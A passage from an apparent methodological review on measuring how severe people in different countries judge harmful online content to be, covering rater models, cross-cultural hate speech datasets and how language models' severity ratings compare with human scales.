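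Severity labels pose a deeper problem, because response consistency and vignette equivalence are hard to satisfy together. If the reference images closely resemble the images to be judged, response consistency is easy to accept, since raters are doing the same task throughout. But vignette equivalence then requires raters in both countries to find the reference images equally severe, and whether they do is what the project set out to discover. Severity in perception-based labelling exists only in raters' judgements, unlike whether Moses can vote, which is a fact. It might be easier to accept that a different kind of reference image, such as cuts of increasing depth, is equally severe everywhere. Raters would then have to use the same thresholds for cuts as for nudity. Gottfredson's students' strictness about vice was only weakly related to their strictness about bodily harm, which suggests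 that people don't.

### One answer key or several

In these methods the researcher decides in advance which groups to compare. Other models look for groups in the raters' answers. Cultural consensus theory, which the anthropologists A. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder published in 1986, treats a culture as a shared answer key that nobody has written down. In the version for yes-or-no questions, rater i knows the culture's answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses. Two raters then give the same answer with probability

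DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / 2

If D is 0.8 for one rater and 0.5 for the other, they agree on 70% of the questions. If all raters share one answer key, one number per rater is enough to predict how often any two of them agree. The analyst checks for a single key with a factor analysis of the raters, in which the first factor should be much larger than the second (three times is a common rule of thumb). If there are two keys, raters agree more within their own group than across groups, and a large second factor appears. Later versions of the model estimate several keys at once and can handle graded labels. If an analyst fits only one key, however, people with a minority view look like people who know little about their own culture.

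Mixture Rasch models, which the German psychologist Jürgen Rost introduced in 1990, assume that every rater belongs to one of several hidden classes. Each class has its own set of item severities, and a Rasch model holds within it. The probability of a whole set of answers x from one rater is

P(x) = π₁P₁(x) + π₂P₂(x) + …

where π₁ is the share of raters in class 1 and P₁(x) is the probability of those answers in that class. The analyst fits one class, then two, then three, and stops when a better fit no longer justifies the extra parameters. The model can detect two equal groups that rank items in opposite orders, which averaged paired comparisons hide, because it uses each rater's full pattern of answers. But a class may also consist of people who like extreme labels or who click carelessly. The severities in each class also have their own zero, so comparing levels between classes again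 requires anchors.

Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, used a related model that infers the number of rater groups from the data. Ten people labelled 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not. The number each person labelled as racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. The model allows each rater a separate threshold for calling a comment racist, yet it divided the raters into groups of six and four, each with its own scale of how racist the comments are. The two scales correlated at 0.60. The groups disagreed mostly about political comments that mixed opinion with possible hostility. Cucco and colleagues show that two correlated scales fit better than two uncorrelated ones, but they report no such comparison with a single scale.

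The ten raters had similar social backgrounds, so the two scales don't correspond to two cultures. This suggests another explanation for the averages of 1.0 and 2.0. Suppose both countries contain the same two groups of raters, and the first group rates the image 0.67 on average while the second rates it 2.33. If the first group makes up 80% of raters in country A and 20% in country B, the averages are 1.0 and 2.0, even though neither country has its own scale.

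### Three pools of American raters

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings from three pools of raters in the United States, one of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of the same 25,500 news comments. The table shows the control pool's odds of giving a higher rating, relative to each of the other pools.

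| Label | Relative to African American raters | Relative to LGBTQ raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Most of the differences are small. African American raters were more likely than the control pool to see threats but less likely to see insults, so no single correction for strictness would remove both differences. The screening may have made the pools more alike, because candidates had to match at least 75% of a set of prepared answers, and the recruiting company chose the most accurate candidates. However, Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about the two identity groups out of the screening test.

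On about 12% of comments, a pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. Some of these differences are due to chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1, the averages of two random groups of five raters from the same population will differ by at least one point in more than 10% of cases. Ratings probably varied less than that on most comments, but Goyal and colleagues don't report how often two halves of the same pool would have disagreed.

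In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, a comment sarcastically said that a man was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. All five control raters found it toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another comment pointed out that a killer was black and his victims white. All five African American raters found that toxic, and no control rater did. The two pools therefore rank these comments in opposite orders, which different thresholds can't explain. Goyal and colleagues picked the examples from the 100 largest differences, so the examples don't show how common such reversals are.

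Sachdeva and colleagues also studied raters in the United States. Like Sang and Stanton and Cucco and colleagues, they didn't compare raters who answered in different languages. So translation can't explain the differences these studies found, and most of the raters within each study presumably knew the same slurs and the same news. Even if such groups differ only slightly, raters from different countries could differ much more. Researchers comparing countries would also have to check the translation, for example by randomly assigning bilingual raters to one version of the questions or the other. If those who get the second version give higher labels to the same images, the wording accounts for at least part of the gap between the countries.

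## What cross-country studies have found

Jiang and colleagues studied whether people in different countries agree on which content is worse by surveying 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. They took 66 kinds of harmful content from platforms' rules and turned each into a scenario, such as seeing a post that calls people from a certain country insects. Each participant judged 33 random scenarios in the main language of their country, so each scenario got about 100 answers per country. Facebook funded the study.

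Participants judged severity mostly in money. They named the fine they would impose on the person who posted the content and the amount Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content. Either could be any number from zero up. They also rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point Likert scale from "not at all" to "extremely".

To limit the effect of absurdly large sums, Jiang and colleagues capped the top 5% of answers. They then rescaled each person's answers to each money question:

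x′ = 550,000 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The mildest item each person saw got 0 and the worst got 550,000. A country's severity score for a kind of content is the mean of the average fine and the average removal cost there. Because everyone's answers cover the same range, a country's general strictness can't affect how it ranks the 66 kinds.

### How far the rankings agree

The correlation between two countries' severity rankings ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines), with an average of about 0.76. By comparison, disability weights from four European countries correlated at 0.86 to 0.94. Jiang and colleagues sorted the eight countries into five clusters, but the clusters are not very distinct. For example, the rankings of the Philippines and the United States, which are in different clusters, correlate more strongly (0.84) than those of Vietnam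 and Indonesia (0.81), which are in the same cluster.

The sexualisation of minors and the depiction of self-injury each ranked 45 places higher in severity in one country than in another. Of the 66 kinds of content, 18 differed by at least 33 places between countries.

Some of this movement is chance. On the curve Jiang and colleagues fitted, neighbouring kinds of harmful content in the middle of the American list were only about 2,200 points apart. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 150,000, the average of 100 answers would have a typical error of 15,000, or about seven places. The highest and lowest ranks among eight countries would then often be 20 places apart even if all eight countries agreed. The 45-place movement is well beyond that, though it is also the largest among 66 kinds. Comparing two random halves of the same country's participants would show how much was chance.

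Differences between whole topics are harder to dismiss. For five of the nine topics, the table shows the median severity rank of the kinds of content in each, from 1 (most severe) to 66 (least severe).

| Topic | United States | Brazil | Egypt | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | 5.5 | 9 | 18.5 | 18 |
| Violence | 23 | 27 | 43 | 40 |
| Sexual content | 32 | 39.5 | 21.5 | 43.5 |
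| Regulated goods, such as drugs | 42 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 23 |
| Platform abuse and spam | 59.5 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 56.5 |

American participants tended to rank violence as more severe than sexual content, and Egyptian participants did the reverse. Neither a correction for how strict each group was nor a composite score with fixed weights for violence and sex could fit both rankings.

Countries agreed most about the mildest and the gravest content. Clickbait ranked last in six countries and second to last in Egypt and Vietnam, while the worst harms to children ranked near the top everywhere. Countries disagreed more about content in the middle of the list, and most about the sale of marijuana. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a kind of content can rank near the top overall only if most countries put it there, while one in the middle overall may have ranked 30th everywhere, or 5th in some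 countries and 60th in others. The agreement at the ends is also of limited use to moderators, who can already tell the mildest content from the gravest without a severity scale.

### Whether severity grows exponentially

When Jiang and colleagues sorted each country's 66 values and plotted them, the values rose slowly at first and more steeply towards the top. They fitted the curve

y = A × e^(kx)

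where y is severity and x is the rank, this time counting from 1 for the mildest kind to 66 for the gravest. For the United States, A is 28,545 and k is 0.029, so severity doubles about every 24 ranks. They concluded that perceived severity grows exponentially in all eight countries, and that the gap between the worst and second-worst kinds is much larger than the gap between the two mildest.

The shape of a curve that plots severity against rank depends on which harms are on the list. Suppose people rate five harms at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The curve rises slowly and then jumps. If the researchers had instead listed harms that people rate at 10, 70, 80, 90 and 100, the curve would jump at the start and then level off, with no change in how people judged any harm. An exponential curve therefore describes the mix of mild and grave harms in the survey. It can't show how severity grows, because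 a harm's rank depends on which other harms are listed.

The good fit is also weak evidence. The exponential curve accounts for 95% of the variation in the American values, but sorted values always rise, and many curves fit them well. A straight line would account for about 95% of the variation even in values that lay exactly on the American curve. The exponential curve fits poorly at the ends of the list, where it makes the gravest kind of content 6.6 times as severe as the mildest, while the actual figure was 14.8. The rate of growth also differs between countries, with the fitted curve rising 2.7-fold from bottom to top in India and 7.5-fold in Vietnam.

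Jiang and colleagues highlight a ratio of 14.8, or "almost 15x", between child exploitation imagery and clickbait. They suggest that such ratios could help platforms decide how many cases of spam equal one case of something worse. But the rescaling subtracts each person's lowest answer, which changes the ratios. Someone who would fine clickbait $100 and child exploitation imagery $200 sets the second fine at twice the first, but after rescaling the answers are 0 and 550,000. The rescaling also affects the shape of the curve, because one enormous fine pushes nearly all of that person's other answers close to 0.

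On the Likert scale, child exploitation imagery scored 4.68 in the United States and clickbait 2.48, a ratio of only 1.9. Jiang and colleagues think the scale hides the real differences, since respondents can't choose anything above "extremely upsetting". They may be right, but this ratio is also arbitrary, because numbering the five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would raise it to 2.5. The two formats also asked about different things, one about upset and the other about fines, and people can want a heavy fine for something that doesn't upset them much.

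### The same posts in several countries

Jiang and colleagues asked about descriptions of content, but other researchers have shown the same posts to raters in several countries. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built the CREHate dataset from 1,580 English posts. Five raters in each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States read a definition of hate speech and labelled each post as hateful or not. Each country's label for a post was the one most of its raters chose. The labels from all five countries matched on 56% of the posts.

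The labels of two countries matched on 78.8% of posts on average. Small groups often disagree by chance, so Lee and colleagues also repeatedly drew two groups of five from the 25 raters of each post, ignoring nationality. The labels of these mixed groups matched on 81% of posts. By this comparison, nationality reduced agreement by only about two percentage points on average. The true effect may be larger, because the mixed groups contain people from different countries, whose disagreements make the majority label less predictable. Two separate groups from the same country would be a better baseline, but that would take ten raters per country for each post.

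Labels from Australia and Britain matched on 83.7% of posts, while those from Singapore and South Africa matched on 74.0%. Part of this difference may be due to the recruitment platform rather than the country, because Lee and colleagues recruited Singaporeans through one platform, Americans through another and everyone else through a third.

Two of the researchers examined 400 of the posts on which countries disagreed, and sarcasm was the most common reason they found. Local knowledge probably mattered too. Agreement averaged 80% on posts from an older, largely American collection and 76% on posts the team had gathered using insults and group names from the other four countries. For example, Australian and British raters called a complaint about the attitude of Malays hateful, but Singaporean raters did not.

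*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) compared countries that don't share a language. The researchers translated the captions of 300 memes from English into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers checked the translations. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled the memes in their own language. The labels from all five countries matched for 44% of the memes. Labels from pairs of countries matched for 74% on average, compared with 79% for groups of mixed nationality, so nationality had a larger effect than in CREHate.

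The United States and India agreed least, on 67% of the memes. American raters labelled 51% of the memes hateful and Indian raters labelled 60%. Together, these figures imply that about 21% were hateful only to the Indian raters and about 12% only to the American ones. A lower threshold among Indian raters can't explain disagreements in both directions. If that were the only difference, Indian raters would have labelled everything hateful that the Americans did, and the two countries would have disagreed on only 9% of the memes. Chance can produce disagreements in both directions, though, and even mixed groups disagreed on 21% of the memes.

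Bui and colleagues asked seven bilingual people with ties to both countries to explain these disagreements. About 85% of the explanations concerned culture, such as social norms or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, and 5% concerned language errors. Because the seven were asked for explanations, they may have given cultural reasons for some disagreements that were due to chance.

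A label can depend heavily on what raters know. For example, only the German raters found a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. Hundreds of people had reported sexual offences in Cologne on New Year's Eve in 2015, which set off a dispute over refugees. Even a strict rater who has never heard of this will miss the point of the meme.

### Twenty-one countries and a graded scale

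The labels in CREHate and Multi3Hate are only yes or no. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) used five levels, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 of 4,554 online comments, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. Half of the comments were ones that earlier raters had tended to disagree about, so the dataset will exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary comments.

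All the comments were in English, and raters had to report that they read and wrote it well. They could also answer "I do not understand this message". Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this answer about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in China's cultural region and sub-Saharan Africa. Americans are unlikely to have understood English comments less well than Chinese raters did, so people in some regions are probably more willing to admit that they don't understand. Regions may also differ in how readily raters choose "extremely offensive".

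Davani and colleagues also gave every rater a questionnaire on moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity. They used the answers to sort the raters into six groups and found that the mix of groups differed by region. Regional differences in labels could therefore partly reflect these different mixes rather than a separate scale in each region.

### What cultural zones add

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found that only eight of 1,062 candidate safety datasets record both the raters' demographics and where they come from. The eight include D3CODE, CREHate, Jiang and colleagues' survey, and the set of images with the man under red paint.

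They assigned each rater to a cultural zone, such as English-speaking, Confucian or African-Islamic. The zones come from a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who used the World Values Survey to give each country two scores. One score runs from traditional to secular values, the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. For datasets with graded labels, Saakyan and colleagues' model is

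rating = average + demographics + zone + rater + item + error

In six of the eight datasets, adding the zone improved a model that already included age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The improvement was small. Adding zones reduced the variance between raters by 4.6% on average across the eight datasets. Much of that average comes from a dataset on stereotypes in images, where the reduction was 18.5%, compared with an average of 2.7% in the other seven. In the image dataset, raters from each culture judged a separate set of images, so some of the apparent differences between raters may have been differences between the images.

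In D3CODE, raters from the African-Islamic zone rated comments 0.30 points higher on average than English-speaking raters, and those from the Confucian zone rated them 0.19 points lower. Individual raters within a zone differed more, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 points. Women rated comments 0.26 points higher than men in the English-speaking zone but 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. D3CODE was the only dataset in which the effects of demographics such as gender clearly differed between zones.

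These models test only for different thresholds, because the zone term, like the raters' traits in Li and colleagues' regressions, adds the same amount to every item. Zones can therefore order items very differently even when the zone effect is small. For example, if raters in one zone give a nude a 3 and a bloody corpse a 1, while raters in another give the nude a 1 and the corpse a 3, both zones average 2 and the estimated zone effect is 0.

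A model without zones or demographics divides the variance as follows. The CREHate figures are less comparable because models for yes-or-no labels fix the remainder by convention.

| Dataset | Items, including topics | Raters | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, "upsetting" ratings | 12% | 34% | 54% |
| D3CODE | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| CREHate | 53% | 7% | 41% |

In both graded datasets, differences between items and in raters' general strictness together explain less than half of the variance in ratings. The rest includes both differences in how raters rank the items and careless errors. Without repeat ratings, an analyst can't separate the two for individual raters, but could still check whether raters from the same country share part of this remaining variance. Averaging by country would preserve shared views, while careless errors would mostly cancel out.

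### Items that only one culture finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues come closer to testing the order when they count items that only one culture finds unsafe. They divide the map of values into four quadrants: secular or traditional, combined with survival or self-expression. For each item, they estimate the probability H that most people in a quadrant would call it unsafe. The score of quadrant 1 is then

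S₁ = H₁ × (1 − H₂) × (1 − H₃) × (1 − H₄)

or fewer factors if some quadrants have too few raters. An item counts as culturally sensitive if one quadrant scores above 0.5. Suppose two quadrants have three raters each. All three call the item unsafe in one quadrant, and one of the three does in the other. The estimates of H are 0.94 and 0.31, so the first quadrant scores 0.94 × 0.69 = 0.65 and the item counts as sensitive.

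Using this rule, Saakyan and colleagues classed 11% to 14% of items as sensitive in the four largest datasets they could test, and 3% (two of 66) in Jiang and colleagues' survey. The average over six datasets was 10.5%. It fell to 3.4% when they raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, and to 0.4% at 0.9.

With few raters, chance alone can make an item look sensitive. If an item divides people evenly in both quadrants, and each quadrant has three raters, it will count as sensitive 22% of the time. Clear-cut items would rarely count as sensitive by chance. Most of the items had more than three raters per quadrant, so chance should matter less, and a comparison with randomly formed groups, like the one for CREHate, would show how much less.

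A quadrant could also produce sensitive items just by being stricter, even if it ranks comments in the same order as the others. For D3CODE, Saakyan and colleagues counted every label above the lowest as unsafe, so a comment that one quadrant finds slightly offensive and the others find harmless counts as unsafe in only that quadrant. There were 289 comments that only raters from the traditional, survival quadrant found unsafe. If these raters were just stricter than everyone else, there should be hardly any comments that only another quadrant found unsafe. But there were 126 that only raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found unsafe, which suggests that the two quadrants rank some comments differently.

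Saakyan and colleagues give two examples of raters from different cultural quadrants disagreeing. One comment called the Catholic Church's conduct disgusting. All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant objected to it, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. In another dataset, 11 of 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found a post praising Uganda's fight against homosexuality hateful, compared with one of five from the secular, survival quadrant.

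### Severity and the response people want

Fines, demands for removal and severity labels can differ between countries for reasons that have little to do with how bad people think the content is. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a hateful post that called for the punishment of "filthy animals". They varied only whether the post attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Participants then chose what the platform should do, from nothing to suspending the account.

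Support for removing the post or suspending the account ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. About 14% of Americans wanted the platform to do nothing, compared with 3% to 4% of Brazilians and South Africans. But someone can find the post vile and still think platforms should leave it up. In all ten countries, people who put free speech ahead of protection from harm were less likely to want removal or suspension. Support among people near opposite ends of the scale between these two priorities differed by 11 percentage points in Slovakia and by 30 in Sweden and the United States.

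Theocharis and colleagues measured whether people wanted action taken against one post, so their results are weak evidence of whether countries would rank different posts in the same order. The post's three versions, which attacked someone's gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation, offer a hint. In the United States, only 48% wanted removal or suspension for the attack on gender, against about 60% for the other two. In South Africa, 84% wanted it for the attack on gender, and support was also high for ethnicity. A project that asks raters whether content should stay up would mix their views about what platforms should remove into its severity labels.

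Even when people do judge harm, their ratings may differ between countries because the same content has different consequences. *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (University of Michigan, 2023) summarises a survey of nearly 4,000 people in 14 countries. People outside the United States considered online insults more harmful than people in the United States did, and the difference was largest where insults damage a family's reputation. Amna Batool, one of the researchers, says that damage to a woman's reputation can lead to divorce, domestic abuse or even murder. If so, the same insult is more dangerous in some places, and raters there may be right to label it as more severe.

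Participants in all 14 countries rated the sharing of sexual photos without consent as the most harmful of four kinds of harassment. Among Jiang and colleagues' 66 kinds of harmful content, Egyptian participants ranked the same offence relatively high, while Americans and Brazilians ranked it relatively low. The findings are compatible, because an offence can be rated worse than insults, rumours and fake accounts everywhere and still rank very differently between countries on a list that also includes terrorism and the sale of human organs.

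### Whether people everywhere rank core wrongs alike

The legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban made the strongest case for a shared ranking in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007). They argued that people everywhere largely agree on the relative seriousness of core wrongs, meaning physical harm, taking property and cheating in exchanges. In their main study, people ranked 24 short scenarios by how much punishment the offender deserved, from none to the punishment for murder with torture. The rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.95, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. For other countries, Robinson and Kurzban relied mainly on earlier research.

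The corresponding figure for Jiang and colleagues' eight countries is about 0.79, if their rank correlations are Spearman correlations, the usual kind. Averaging over 100 people removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so one would expect a figure above 0.95. But most of the 66 kinds of content lie outside Robinson and Kurzban's core, and Robinson and Kurzban found much less agreement about offences outside it, such as drug use and prostitution. Jiang and colleagues' countries differed widely on similar content, including marijuana sales and sexual content.

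Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman replied in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism* (2010) that Robinson and Kurzban had chosen cases that would produce agreement. The scenarios leave little doubt about who did what to whom and why, but real disputes are often about those facts. People can agree that murder is worse than assault and still disagree about whether a woman who shot her violent husband was defending herself. On this view, "core wrong" partly describes cases that people already see the same way, and culture influences which cases those are.

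Jiang and colleagues' scenarios also gave participants the answers to some of these questions. Moderators who see only the pictures often have to decide whether the person in them agreed to their publication, but participants were told that somebody had posted revenge porn. People in different countries could therefore agree fairly well on how to rank offences and still label actual posts differently, as the raters of the Cologne meme did.

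## Whether language models rate severity on the human scale

Language models now produce many of the severity labels that people used to give. They screen posts, score chatbots' answers during training and sometimes, as with the configurable reward model, rank kinds of violation by severity. If models label most of the data, a rating of 3 will come to reflect how models use the scale. Comparing models with people then raises the same questions as comparing raters in two countries, namely whether both groups put items in the same order and whether they leave the same distances between them.

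A high correlation suggests that a model orders situations much as people do, but its ratings can still differ from theirs. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two ChatGPT models with 940 people, who had rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's average ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. Both models (text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o) are old, but newer models also match the order of people's ratings better than the distances between them.

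### Nine models answer the Berkeley questions

Sachdeva and Boudol gave nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the older Llama 3.3 70B, the questions behind the Berkeley hate speech scale. Each model answered them once for each of 5,990 comments that at least four people had already labelled. Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted the many-facet Rasch model to the models' answers alone, so the human labels did not affect the comments' severity scores.

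The resulting scores put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The wide range of comments makes a high correlation easier to reach, but the agreement is still close.

The questions are spaced differently on the models' scale, though. Disrespect, insults and attacks on a group are about as far apart as on the human scale, but dehumanisation, violence and mass killing are much further up. A comment has to be more extreme before models agree that it dehumanises people or calls for killing them. Greater consistency among the models can't fully explain this, because it would stretch the whole scale, and the lower part is nearly the same on both.

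Two comments illustrate the difference. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people found it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models. 75% of people considered the comment about attacking disabled people a call for mass killing. Eight of the nine models agreed with most people that it was violent, but only one found it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol picked these comments from the largest disagreements. Models may read the gravest questions more literally than people do. The genocide question does ask about "the deliberate killing of a large group of people", so the models' answer might be the better one in guideline-based labelling.

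The models label comments as hate speech more readily than people do, even though the same model can be more lenient than people about violence. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training has taught the models to apply this label whenever negative language appears near the name of a targeted group. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall threshold predicted.

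### Agreement among models

The nine models may disagree with people even where they agree with one another. The table shows five of the ten questions for 70 reference comments, each labelled by more than 200 people. The last column averages each model's agreement with the median human answer, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

| Question about the comment | Alpha among people | Alpha among models | Kappa, models with people |
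|---|---|---|---|
| Disrespect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Dehumanises | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Calls for violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Calls for mass killing | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Is hate speech | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Models agreed with one another more than people did on every question except mass killing. Their agreement on hate speech was among the highest for any question, but their ratings there matched people's least, so a project that checked its hate speech labels with a second model would have found almost nothing wrong.

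Measuring agreement also didn't show that some labels fail to work as separate steps. The models' answers on violence had an alpha of 0.76, although the steps between the answers were out of order. The steps for dehumanisation and mass killing were also badly disordered, while those for sentiment, disrespect and humiliation were in order. Models resemble people in this respect, since the Berkeley team had to reduce the same three questions to yes or no for human raters.

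### Thresholds that change with the model

To compare thresholds, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the severity of each reference comment and the difficulty of each question at their values on the human scale, then estimated only the models' thresholds and the steps between answers. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they flag comments more readily. The values ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B.

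When Llama has a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers, GPT-5.4 has about a 25% chance. A platform that switched from Llama to GPT-5.4 would therefore measure less hate speech even if its users posted the same things.

Such a decline is likely when platforms upgrade their models. Across 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of 0.52), so they flagged less. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that better models may make finer distinctions, that training methods may have changed, or that more of the recent models reason before they answer. Capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in thresholds, and models from the same company often differed widely.

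Thresholds can also depend on how the questions are arranged. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, so that the question about mass killing came first and the one about sentiment came last, most of the nine models flagged less, but the change was significant only for the four least capable. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the higher answer fell by nearly half. Asking each question separately made little difference to most models, but it lowered MiniMax M2.5's threshold from −0.40 to −1.03.

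A model's threshold also depends on which group a comment targets. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine models on 14 target groups and found a significant shift in threshold for 82 of the 126 pairs of model and group. Chance would produce about 13, even at the loosest significance level they mark. All nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims, and most had higher ones for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, thresholds were generally higher in the more capable models and lower in the less capable ones.

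These shifts are measured against scores from American crowd workers, whose own thresholds vary with the target. If those workers underrated abuse of Muslims, an unbiased model would appear to have a low threshold for it. The test shows that models and people differ in how they treat the groups, but not which of them treats the groups equally.

### Whose scale to use

Anchoring to the human scale preserves the meaning of the scores. On that scale, the violence question has a difficulty of 2.22, so a typical rater has an even chance of saying that a comment with a severity of 2.22 calls for violence. If the same question had a difficulty of 4 on a scale calibrated on models' ratings alone, a typical model would say yes to a comment at 2.22 only 14% of the time. A platform that kept its cut-off of 2.22 on the new scale would remove many comments that hardly any model would rate as a call for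 violence.

An anchored scale needs human labels for the kind of content in question, and any faults in those labels carry over to the scale. Every departure from the labels also counts as a peculiarity of the model, even where the model has followed the question more closely than the raters did. A scale calibrated by models is much cheaper, and a team could build one in a few days for a language in which it has no raters, but the scores would have no established relation to human judgements of harm. One compromise is to have people label a modest set of reference items in each language and anchor the models to those labels, though the languages would still need to be linked to one another.

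### Imitating raters from other cultures

Some researchers want to use language models in place of raters they lack. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* cites earlier findings that models' moral judgements match those of English speakers well but those of people around the world less well. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could do better if trained or told to imitate particular cultures.

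Saakyan and colleagues used 7,119 items from D3CODE, CREHate and DICES-990, a set of chatbot conversations that people in the United States and India had rated for safety. For each item, a model predicted whether most raters in each of the four quadrants of the values map would call it unsafe. They trained two small models on part of the data and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant would.

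The measure of success was F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags. A useful model has to beat the trivial strategy of calling everything unsafe, which gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the items are unsafe. The models beat it on CREHate and DICES-990 but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants. On D3CODE, they did no better than that strategy for the secular, survival quadrant or the traditional, self-expression quadrant.

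This is good evidence against using these models as substitutes, but weaker evidence about models in general. All four were small, and larger ones might have learned more about the cultures concerned. The target was also partly noise, because a quadrant's verdict on an item sometimes depended on three people, and no model can predict which three a project will recruit.

Models did somewhat better at finding disputed items, those that only one quadrant considers unsafe, so that people could review them first. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to tell 485 disputed items in D3CODE from 485 that all quadrants considered safe. The models reached F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.71, compared with about 0.67 for calling every item disputed, and only the 0.72 was statistically significant. Disputed items make up 11% of D3CODE rather than half, so a real review queue would contain more false alarms.

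The test also left out items that every quadrant finds unsafe. Models trained to spot disputed items were also good at spotting plainly unsafe ones, so they may be detecting mild offensiveness instead of disagreement. Even a modest improvement could be worthwhile for a team that can afford extra raters for only some items, provided the team also sends those raters a random sample to show what the model misses.

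### Scores and comparisons from models

Models that order items well may space them badly because of how they produce numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* on three kinds of political text: survey answers that expressed fear of immigration, negative campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in the US Congress. They used the Bradley-Terry model to turn people's pairwise comparisons of the texts into reference scores.

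When models scored each text directly from 1 to 9, their scores clustered on a few numbers, which differed between models. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8, although the reference scores were spread over the whole range.

One remedy uses the probabilities that a model assigns to all nine answers, not just its most likely one. If the model gives a 6 a probability of 0.6, a 7 a probability of 0.3 and an 8 a probability of 0.1, the weighted score is

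0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.5

This works less well when a model is nearly certain of one answer, because the average then hardly moves. Many companies also don't reveal the full set of probabilities.

Another remedy is to have the model compare texts in pairs, as the people had done. People usually judge more reliably this way than when they give scores. Licht and colleagues found no such advantage for models after weighting the models' direct scores. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B's weighted scores for the advertisements had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the reference, while its pairwise judgments had one of 0.87. A much smaller model, trained on 2,000 human comparisons, did about as well as the best prompted models, and better on grandstanding.

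Models with similar rank correlations differed widely in how they spaced their ratings. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B ordered the advertisements almost equally well (0.91 and 0.89), but Llama's typical error was more than twice as large, at 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 against Qwen's 0.13. Either model would be adequate for sorting a moderation queue, but if a reward multiplies safety by helpfulness, Llama's errors could change which answer gets the higher reward.

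Even these errors are measured against the spacing that the Bradley-Terry model imposed on people's choices. The human order was also sometimes wrong. Licht and colleagues showed four new annotators pairs of survey answers that a model and the human scale had ordered very differently. The annotators mostly agreed with the model's order, though two of the four had co-written the study.

### One coherent rater or one quantity

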